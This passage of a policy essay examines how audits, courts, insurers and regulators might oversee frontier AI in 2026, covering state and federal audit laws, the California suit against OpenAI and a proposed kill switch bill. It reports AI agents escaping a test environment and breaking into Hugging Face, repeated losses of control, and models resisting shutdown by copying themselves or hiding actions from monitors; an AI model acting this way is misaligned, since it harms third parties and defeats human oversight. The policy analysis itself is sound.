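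Supporters see the lack of a fixed test as an advantage. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Each applicant would submit its own methods for government approval. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, favours having several verifiers compete to improve their methods, with the government able to revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice.

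This is a reasonable way to avoid writing a bad test into law, but it leaves the Under Secretary to decide whether an applicant's methods are adequate without an accepted measure of adequacy. Competition among verifiers could also weaken audits if developers prefer the least demanding one. The bill tries to prevent this by basing revocation partly on results. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. For rare catastrophes, though, that evidence might come too late to be much use.

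The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to say whether the response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. For less urgent problems, the bill largely leaves the deadline for carrying out the recommended repairs to later regulations.

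The bill would also have covered more of 2026's incidents than the state laws do. Its reporting triggers are similar, but it counts a loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. But states would lose much of their power in this field. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause limiting state laws is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill, Illinois's audits might never begin. Federal safety audits could take a while to replace them, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

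### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The accord acknowledges that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

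The accord's commitments are voluntary for now. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball (2026) in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

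The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

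Under these deadlines, each company will hire an auditor up to a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The company might naturally ask the new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own advice.

The description of the auditor's job has also shifted. The accord calls for an assessment of whether internal controls work, which is close to a policy audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". Readers could easily take that to mean an outsider will certify the models as safe, which nobody can do yet.

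Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most useful criticism of the accord, that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is still correct.

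Past voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score companies on how well they had kept promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but an outsider can't credit them for it.

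| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, policy audit | FRONTIER Act, verifier | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company obey the law and its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? | Do its controls work? |
| Who chooses the auditor | developer | developer | developer, from licensed firms | developer |
| Access | necessary materials | materials, staff and systems | materials, staff and systems | not defined |
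| Who sees the report | public and officials, redacted | public, redacted | public, redacted; officials in full | board committee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day | $1 million per day | none |
| Status | law; audits from 2028 | bill in committee | bill in committee | auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### What hiring audits found in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

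The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, though it may still be liable under ordinary discrimination law. A job applicant who hears that a tool has "passed" its audit could easily miss this difference between a legal audit and a safety audit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see which tools it uses.

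The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and learned that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, the same gap Desai sees in the accord.

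Frontier developers should be easier to supervise than New York's employers because there are only a few of them, they are well known, and Illinois will keep a public list. But the problems with access and qualifications could easily recur, and SB 315 depends just as heavily on an enforcer who takes an interest.

### What financial auditing can and cannot teach

Financial auditors still make many mistakes, even though they have more than a century of practice, detailed standards and, in the United States, their own regulator. In its 2024 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the figure was 20%. The board chooses many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better, and a poorly supported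 opinion can still be correct.

Auditors are also not very good at catching deliberate deception. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed about one case in ten, fewer than employees or journalists did. Audits may well have deterred other frauds, which would not appear in the data. Still, the low detection rate is a good reason to keep whistleblower protections alongside any audit.

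The Transparency Coalition draws a more hopeful lesson from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the company did. It argues that auditors stake their reputations when they sign. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, and fees like these give an auditor a strong reason not to upset its client.

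### Who should pay the auditor?

In every scheme in the table, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effect of this arrangement comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

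For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

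A legislature could copy most of the Gujarat scheme for AI. Illinois will charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. It could charge them for audits in the same way and choose the auditors itself. A second auditor could then re-examine a sample of the same logs. In Gujarat, anyone with the right instrument could measure the smoke again and get a true reading. Repeat checks would also work well for policy audits, where the facts are dates and records. The main obstacle is that they would work poorly for safety audits, because two honest experts might disagree.

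The incentive problem is probably worse in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one, while a specialist AI auditor might have only three, all in the same small industry.

#### Should auditors be liable?

Another way to make auditors careful is to let people sue them. American investors can sue an accounting firm that certified false figures for a company's share sale. The FRONTIER Act instead makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

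The argument for immunity is that a catastrophe might cost billions of dollars, far more than an auditing firm is worth, and no sensible firm would take a job in which one mistake could ruin it. But near-total immunity also protects a lazy auditor. A legislature could instead make auditors liable for negligence up to a limit, such as ten times the fee. A firm doing a $5 million audit would then risk $50 million, which is enough to make it careful and perhaps little enough to insure. The bill's main alternative to liability is taking away an auditor's licence, which would be a serious threat to a firm that did no other work.

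#### Who would do the work?

An audit of a frontier developer needs people who can gather and document evidence and people who understand how models behave. Desai notes that neither skill is enough on its own. MultiState sees the 2028 start date in Illinois as a chance to build this expertise. The accord's signatories, by contrast, gave themselves four weeks to hire six auditors.

People with the relevant expertise tend to move between the organisations involved. After working on the Carnegie Endowment's report about California's law, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but rules that excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer might leave hardly anyone to hire. Requiring disclosure of such connections and a waiting period seems more realistic.

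Public testers could fill part of the gap. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 model evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The center's staff don't depend on client fees, but they work under agreements with the developers, so a company that disliked the results might cooperate less.

### Can a clean audit make things worse?

An audit can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an audit catches 60 of them and never fails a safe one. Customers would face 40 dangerous models instead of 100. But if the certificate persuaded them to use approved models for sensitive work two and a half times as much as before, the total harm would be the same as it was without the audit.

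It would help if audit reports stated near the top which question the auditor answered, what she was not allowed to see, and which risks she did not examine. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to describe any important limits on their access. Companies would probably still advertise the shortest version of the findings, so regulators would need to object when a firm presents a policy audit as proof of safety. Refusing to audit until the science is ready would avoid false assurance, but it would leave nobody checking whether companies keep the promises they have already made.

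### Auditing for a harm nobody foresaw

An auditor can find out whether a company would notice a harm that nobody has imagined, and what it would do next, even though she can't test for the harm itself. Much of this work is ordinary. She can check whether the monitoring software is switched on for every test, including internal ones, and whether the person on call can stop a test without asking permission. She can also check whether the company keeps its logs long enough to search them later, and whether it knows how to reach the owner of a system that its agent has entered.

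OpenAI would have done badly on some of these questions before the Hugging Face break-in, because its staff did not escalate early warnings and it had not switched on the monitor. An auditor who picked ten recent alerts and traced how each was handled might have discovered the problem without foreseeing that agents would attack another company. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had also ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. An auditor is much more likely to hear of such concerns if she can interview employees. The FRONTIER Act would give her access to staff, while Illinois's law mentions only materials.

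Auditors can also measure readiness by staging faults that the company doesn't know about, such as an agent that contacts a forbidden server or a batch of worrying complaints from users. If the company noticed 12 out of 20, the auditor could report a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The auditor can only stage faults she can imagine, so the detection rate for truly unfamiliar events is probably lower. Varying the faults every year would at least stop the company from preparing only for the previous year's.

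Current plans cover this kind of readiness unevenly. Illinois frameworks must address the risk that a model used internally gets around its developer's oversight, so audits would cover some of 2026's agent incidents. The accord's signatories have promised controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. But SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act are both about catastrophes, so neither would have an auditor check whether a company would notice its chatbot slowly harming lonely teenagers.

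## What can courts, insurers and regulators do with the powers they already have?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, although the state's AI law had not required the company to report it. The attorney general relied on general laws that long predate chatbots. Courts and agencies often respond to new harms this way, by extending powers that legislators gave them for other purposes.

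### How a court extends old law

A judge has to decide a dispute about an AI agent even if no earlier case involved one, so she looks for the closest case and asks whether the differences matter. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Without needing a law about chatbots, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found the airline careless and awarded Moffatt about C$800.

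Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused damage. A company generally owes a duty of care to the people its activities foreseeably endanger, even if they are strangers, as a demolition firm does to passers-by. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if it would not have predicted the exact sequence of events.

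Causation is harder to prove when an AI agent is involved. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's unexpected act came between its conduct and the injury, and an AI company might argue that its agent's decision to break in was such an act. A new California law, AB 316, rules out the simplest version of this argument. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology itself, but can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

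In product liability cases, the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. California's courts ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The victim's case on the second question is stronger if there was a safer alternative, such as the previous version of the same model.

A company's liability for harm done by its AI agent depends a lot on which analogy the judge picks. If the agent is like an employee, the company may be liable for what it does on the job even if the company was careful. If the agent is like ordinary software, the victim will usually have to prove carelessness. The judge could also compare the agent to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not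 been careless himself. That comparison works well for an agent that escapes from a test. However, American courts apply this kind of strict liability to only a few activities, such as blasting, and an AI company could reply that software testing is common and rarely hurts anyone.

### California's case against OpenAI

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, but does not sue for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

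The deception claim looks easier to win because the court doesn't have to decide anything new about AI agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and a judge can compare those assurances with what the company did.

The nuisance claim is bolder. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. In 2017 a California appeals court stretched the idea to hold three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and they eventually settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids. The lead paint decision depended on what the companies knew, which is probably why Bonta emphasizes what OpenAI knew so heavily.

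Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be unpredictable and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and both descriptions could be right. It would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a message board, but not that an agent might hack the wrong computer during a hacking test. OpenAI's staff had also received two alerts in the weeks before the attack.

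According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those cases happened before July, or if staff knew of them by then, the attack looks very foreseeable. Cases that happened or came to light later show that the problem is widespread, but they don't show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

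Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs as proof of earlier fault, because companies would then hesitate to make repairs. This rule may protect OpenAI's estimate that its improved monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in, even though the estimate sounds like an admission that it could have prevented the harm. The rule is less likely to protect OpenAI's published analysis of what went wrong.

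According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants an injunction and an order to end the nuisance, as well as the profits from the practices it complains of and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers (an invented figure). In a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, California judges counted individual communications, and an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million in 2022.

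An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is partly fair, since agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems. But a court can only judge the defendants that somebody brings before it. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued five AI developers under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs.

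The lawsuit may also produce evidence that voluntary inquiries could not. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and he says the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents and penalise it if it refuses. OpenAI can still fight each request, and some of what it discloses may stay under seal.

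### After the first incident

Under an old common-law rule, a dog's owner often escaped liability for the first bite if he had no reason to think the dog dangerous, but he could not claim ignorance after that. Incidents involving AI agents are likely to affect negligence law in a similar way. The Independent Tribune cites legal experts who expect breaches to look more foreseeable as they become more frequent.

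Learned Hand's formula shows why. Under it, a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Suppose that monitoring a set of tests costs $1 million a year and that an escape would do $20 million of damage. A company that honestly puts the chance of an escape at 1% a year expects a loss of $200,000, so skipping the monitoring may be reasonable. If escapes at several companies then raise a sensible estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, and skipping the monitoring looks careless.

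An incident at one company can also put other companies on notice. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was front-page news, so a developer whose agent ended up on the live internet in October would struggle to claim that this was unforeseeable.

The drawback is that the first victims have the weakest case. A company might also decide it is safer not to look for incidents, since each one it finds makes the next more foreseeable. Negligence law discourages this to some extent, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. Once competitors have started reading their logs, a developer that never reads its own can't use its ignorance as a defense.

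### Computer-crime law and the missing intruder

If a person had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act's central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The agents may have had something like an intention, but a court cannot convict them, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

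Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack a company, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, a court might ask whether the break-in was predictable and whether the user deliberately avoided learning how the agent worked, since American courts treat such wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. If nobody could have anticipated what the agent did, criminal intent is very hard to prove. The law firm adds that earlier warnings or disabled safety controls could change that conclusion, and OpenAI had received such warnings and disabled such controls.

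In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest another way to apply the Act, using the part that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. They argue that giving a hacking task to a powerful model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless. They compare this with the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program in 1988 spread much further than he had planned, and with a lawsuit against Porsche over a remote update that allegedly damaged a car.

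The argument is weak on intent, because the quoted wording applies recklessness to the damage but still requires the access to be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that launching the test amounted to intending the access, and no court has yet ruled on that.

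The nearest decision so far comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but against Amazon's wishes. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop, as Wu recounts. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act, according to the Independent Tribune. But Perplexity's agents were doing what their users had asked, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that acts against its operator's wishes.

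Britain may have the same problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the country's computer-misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious damage online should be an offence. A legislature could create such an offence, but it would need to define recklessness carefully, or the law might deter companies from running the tests that reveal what their models can do.

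### Is a chatbot a product?

The lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm raise a different problem, which is whether a chatbot is a product. The families can argue that a product's design was defective, but their case is harder if the chatbot is a service or a form of speech.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by Sewell Setzer's mother against the company behind Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution.

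The ruling was a significant but limited win for the family. Conway had to assume that the mother's account was true, so she did not decide what caused Setzer's death. One trial judge's opinion also does not bind other courts. The line between design and expression may be hard to draw, too. An affectionate manner that keeps a lonely teenager talking is arguably both, because the design of a language model largely determines what it writes.

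Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The terms are not public. A settlement may be the best outcome for a grieving family, who avoid a trial and the risk of losing, but it doesn't establish for anyone else what the law is or what the company did wrong. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that parties who are sued repeatedly can settle the cases likely to produce rulings against them and fight the ones they expect to win. AI companies are now in that position, so the case law on chatbots could eventually favor them more than the disputes as a whole would justify.

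Other cases are still pending. A February 2026 filing in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. One of them concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that his family blames the version of ChatGPT that followed an upgrade to the model GPT-4o. That could help them show a defect, since they may be able to present the earlier version as the safer design. States have started suing too. Florida described its suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT as the first by any state, and Boone counts at least eight states that had sued by November.

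In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The jury accepted that features such as endless scrolling were a cause of psychological harm that had built up over years. That is encouraging for families in the chatbot cases, whose claims are also about gradual harm. The judge supervising the Los Angeles cases had earlier refused to treat social media as a product, so the woman won on negligence alone. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots may therefore be able to win without establishing whether a chatbot is a product.

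A jury's verdict doesn't set a precedent, though, and another jury could decide differently on similar facts. A verdict like this mainly changes what both sides think the remaining cases are worth. Chatbot companies may be in a weaker legal position than social networks in one way, because American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own system.

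| Case | What happened | Use to a later court |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot | an example, not binding |
| *Garcia*, order of May 2025 | judge let most claims proceed and treated the app's design as a product | persuasive, but on untested facts |
| *Garcia*, settlement of January 2026 | confidential terms | none |
| Social media trial, March 2026 | jury found Meta and YouTube negligent | not binding, but affects settlements |
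| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, August 2026 | appeals court thought the hacking claim unlikely to succeed | some weight where an agent acts for a user |
| *California v. OpenAI* | not yet decided | none so far |

### Insuring a risk with no record of losses

If AI companies and their customers expect to lose lawsuits, they will want insurance, and an insurer can require precautions before selling it. Landlords install smoke alarms partly because insurers require them. But to set a price, the insurer has to estimate how frequent and how large claims will be.

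Suppose an insurer has covered 500 companies that use AI agents for a year, with no claims. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the annual rate of claims is below 0.6%. If a typical claim would cost $10 million, the expected loss per customer is between zero and $60,000. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range. Careful companies may then decide the policy is overpriced, leaving the insurer with the customers who have most reason to expect a claim.

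A bigger worry is that the claims may arrive at the same time. A house fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Bristol more likely, but the 500 companies may all use agents built on the same model. If a faulty update caused a $10 million loss at each of them, the insurer would owe $5 billion, having collected at most $30 million in premiums.

Some insurers want to exclude AI from their policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related losses, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Explicit exclusions are at least clear. Many older policies don't mention AI, so customers may only find out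 whether they are covered when they make a claim.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has covered underperforming AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes. These products suit systems with a narrow job, because testers can measure their error rate in advance. The risk that an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems is harder to measure, and therefore harder to price.

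#### Why fire insurers paid for testing

Insurers have sometimes helped create the knowledge they lacked. In 1893 the engineer William Merrill went to Chicago to inspect the electrical installations at the World's Fair. Electricity was new and buildings were catching fire. The next year, with money from local fire insurers, he set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested wires, switches and fire doors, and manufacturers came to want its approval because insurers and city inspectors looked for it.

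The insurers had no long record of electrical fires either. But they were already paying for them, since an ordinary fire policy covered a building whatever started the fire, and testing was much cheaper than paying for burnt buildings. An insurer that has excluded AI from its policies doesn't have that reason to pay for tests, so if exclusions spread, insurers may be less likely to pay for AI testing than they were for electrical testing.

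Electrical testing was also easier than AI evaluation. An engineer could overload a wire in the laboratory and watch it burn, knowing that it would behave in much the same way in a house. AI evaluators can't assume that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in testing, but they can test some of the safeguards around it, such as whether an agent's isolated environment is really isolated. An insurer could reasonably make passing such a test a condition of cover.

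Nuclear power suggests what may happen when the worst case is too large for any insurer. In the 1950s, American insurers would jointly offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the private cover. This got the reactors built, but it left the public with much of the risk, and critics have called the arrangement a subsidy ever since.

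### Eighteen days in June

Governments can act much faster than courts or insurers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and allied countries' cyber defenders. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew both models from everyone a day later.

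The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order came after Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the models returned on 1 July.

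The legal basis was thin. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, and an expert quoted by Gizmodo said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". A company can "export" technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States, but it is unclear whether typing questions into a model on Anthropic's servers gives anyone the technology inside it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulations are a strained fit, and the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

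A company that thinks such an order is illegal or mistaken has few good options. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, and the Commerce Department didn't publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the flaw was as serious as officials believed.

Some people suspected a political motive. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that in February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had picked out Anthropic. None of this proves that officials were punishing the company, and they lifted the order fairly quickly. But a government can't easily show that it had good reasons for an order when it doesn't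 have to give them.

A reasonable case can be made for what the department did. If officials believed that foreign intelligence services could use the flaw to get help with serious cyberattacks, they could not wait for Congress to pass a law, and publishing the details would have helped attackers find it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the department withdrew the controls after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which is how a temporary measure should end. The order was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge would have wanted, though it still deprived many users of a tool they relied on.

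The order's longer-term effect may be larger than its immediate one, because other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and now have good reason to treat an official request as an instruction. The government also asked OpenAI to delay a model. The Center for American Progress argues that the June action turned a supposedly voluntary system for testing models before release into licensing in practice, and R Street notes that the president's own executive order had ruled licensing out.

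### Would a kill switch law be better?

Six weeks after the order, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would give the government an explicit emergency power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems or cut off users' access. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

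Four kinds of event would count: a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities or actions from whatever monitors it; and a loss of control, broadly defined.

The bill would give a company considerably more protection than the June order did. The government would have to match its response to the seriousness of the incident and explain itself to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, although it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would not have authorised the June order, because a flaw in a model's safeguards is not on the list and the power applies only after an incident has occurred. Some will see that as a sensible limit, and others as a serious gap, because officials could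 not act on a danger they discovered before it caused an incident.

The bill also fits the Hugging Face breach badly. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test no longer counted once the agents got out, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It is also aimed at systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The timing may explain the mismatch, because although Lieu and Moran unveiled the bill the day after OpenAI's announcement, the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the announcement.

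In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters of the bill argue that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down a system that has escaped human control. That is a fair point, and building an off switch before anyone needs it takes relatively little effort. Semafor points out a practical problem: models have already tried to resist being switched off, for example by copying themselves elsewhere. A company can cut the power to its own servers, but that won't stop a copy running somewhere the company doesn't know about.

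In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) objects to a kill switch for a different reason. She thinks it solves the problem OpenAI described, a machine too powerful to contain, but that the evidence points to a company that lowered its safeguards and built a poor container. She prefers incident reports, audits of testing, and liability for harm to third parties, and warns that whichever mechanism Congress picks first will be hard to replace. The facts of the breach support her, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, so nobody would have known to use the switch during the attack.

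### Binding, but late and uneven

A court can order a company to pay its victims, change its practices and disclose its records, which people who file incident reports, write standards or carry out audits cannot do. Courts and regulators can also act on harms that legislators did not foresee, as long as a general rule covers them. In 2023, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission used ordinary consumer protection law to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

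But litigation is slow. Families began suing social media companies over addiction in 2022 and got their first jury verdict four years later. Setzer's mother settled without a trial nearly two years after her son's death. California took less than four months to sue OpenAI, but it could easily be years before an appeals court decides whether a badly contained test is a public nuisance, and by then the models involved will be long out of date.

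It also depends on who is willing to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to, though the Independent Tribune reports that he worries about attacks by agents whose makers are not accountable for them. People who never learn that an AI system harmed them can't sue. State attorneys general can fill some of these gaps, and a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI. But a company's chance of being sued will still vary with the state and who holds office there.

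Even a perfect court would not be enough for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster has reason to worry about only a tenth of the damage. Compulsory insurance could help with losses of a few billion dollars, but the nuclear example suggests that insurers won't cover much more without public money. To prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, officials would need a power they can use beforehand. The clearest use of such a power in 2026 was the June order, which relied on a law meant for exports.
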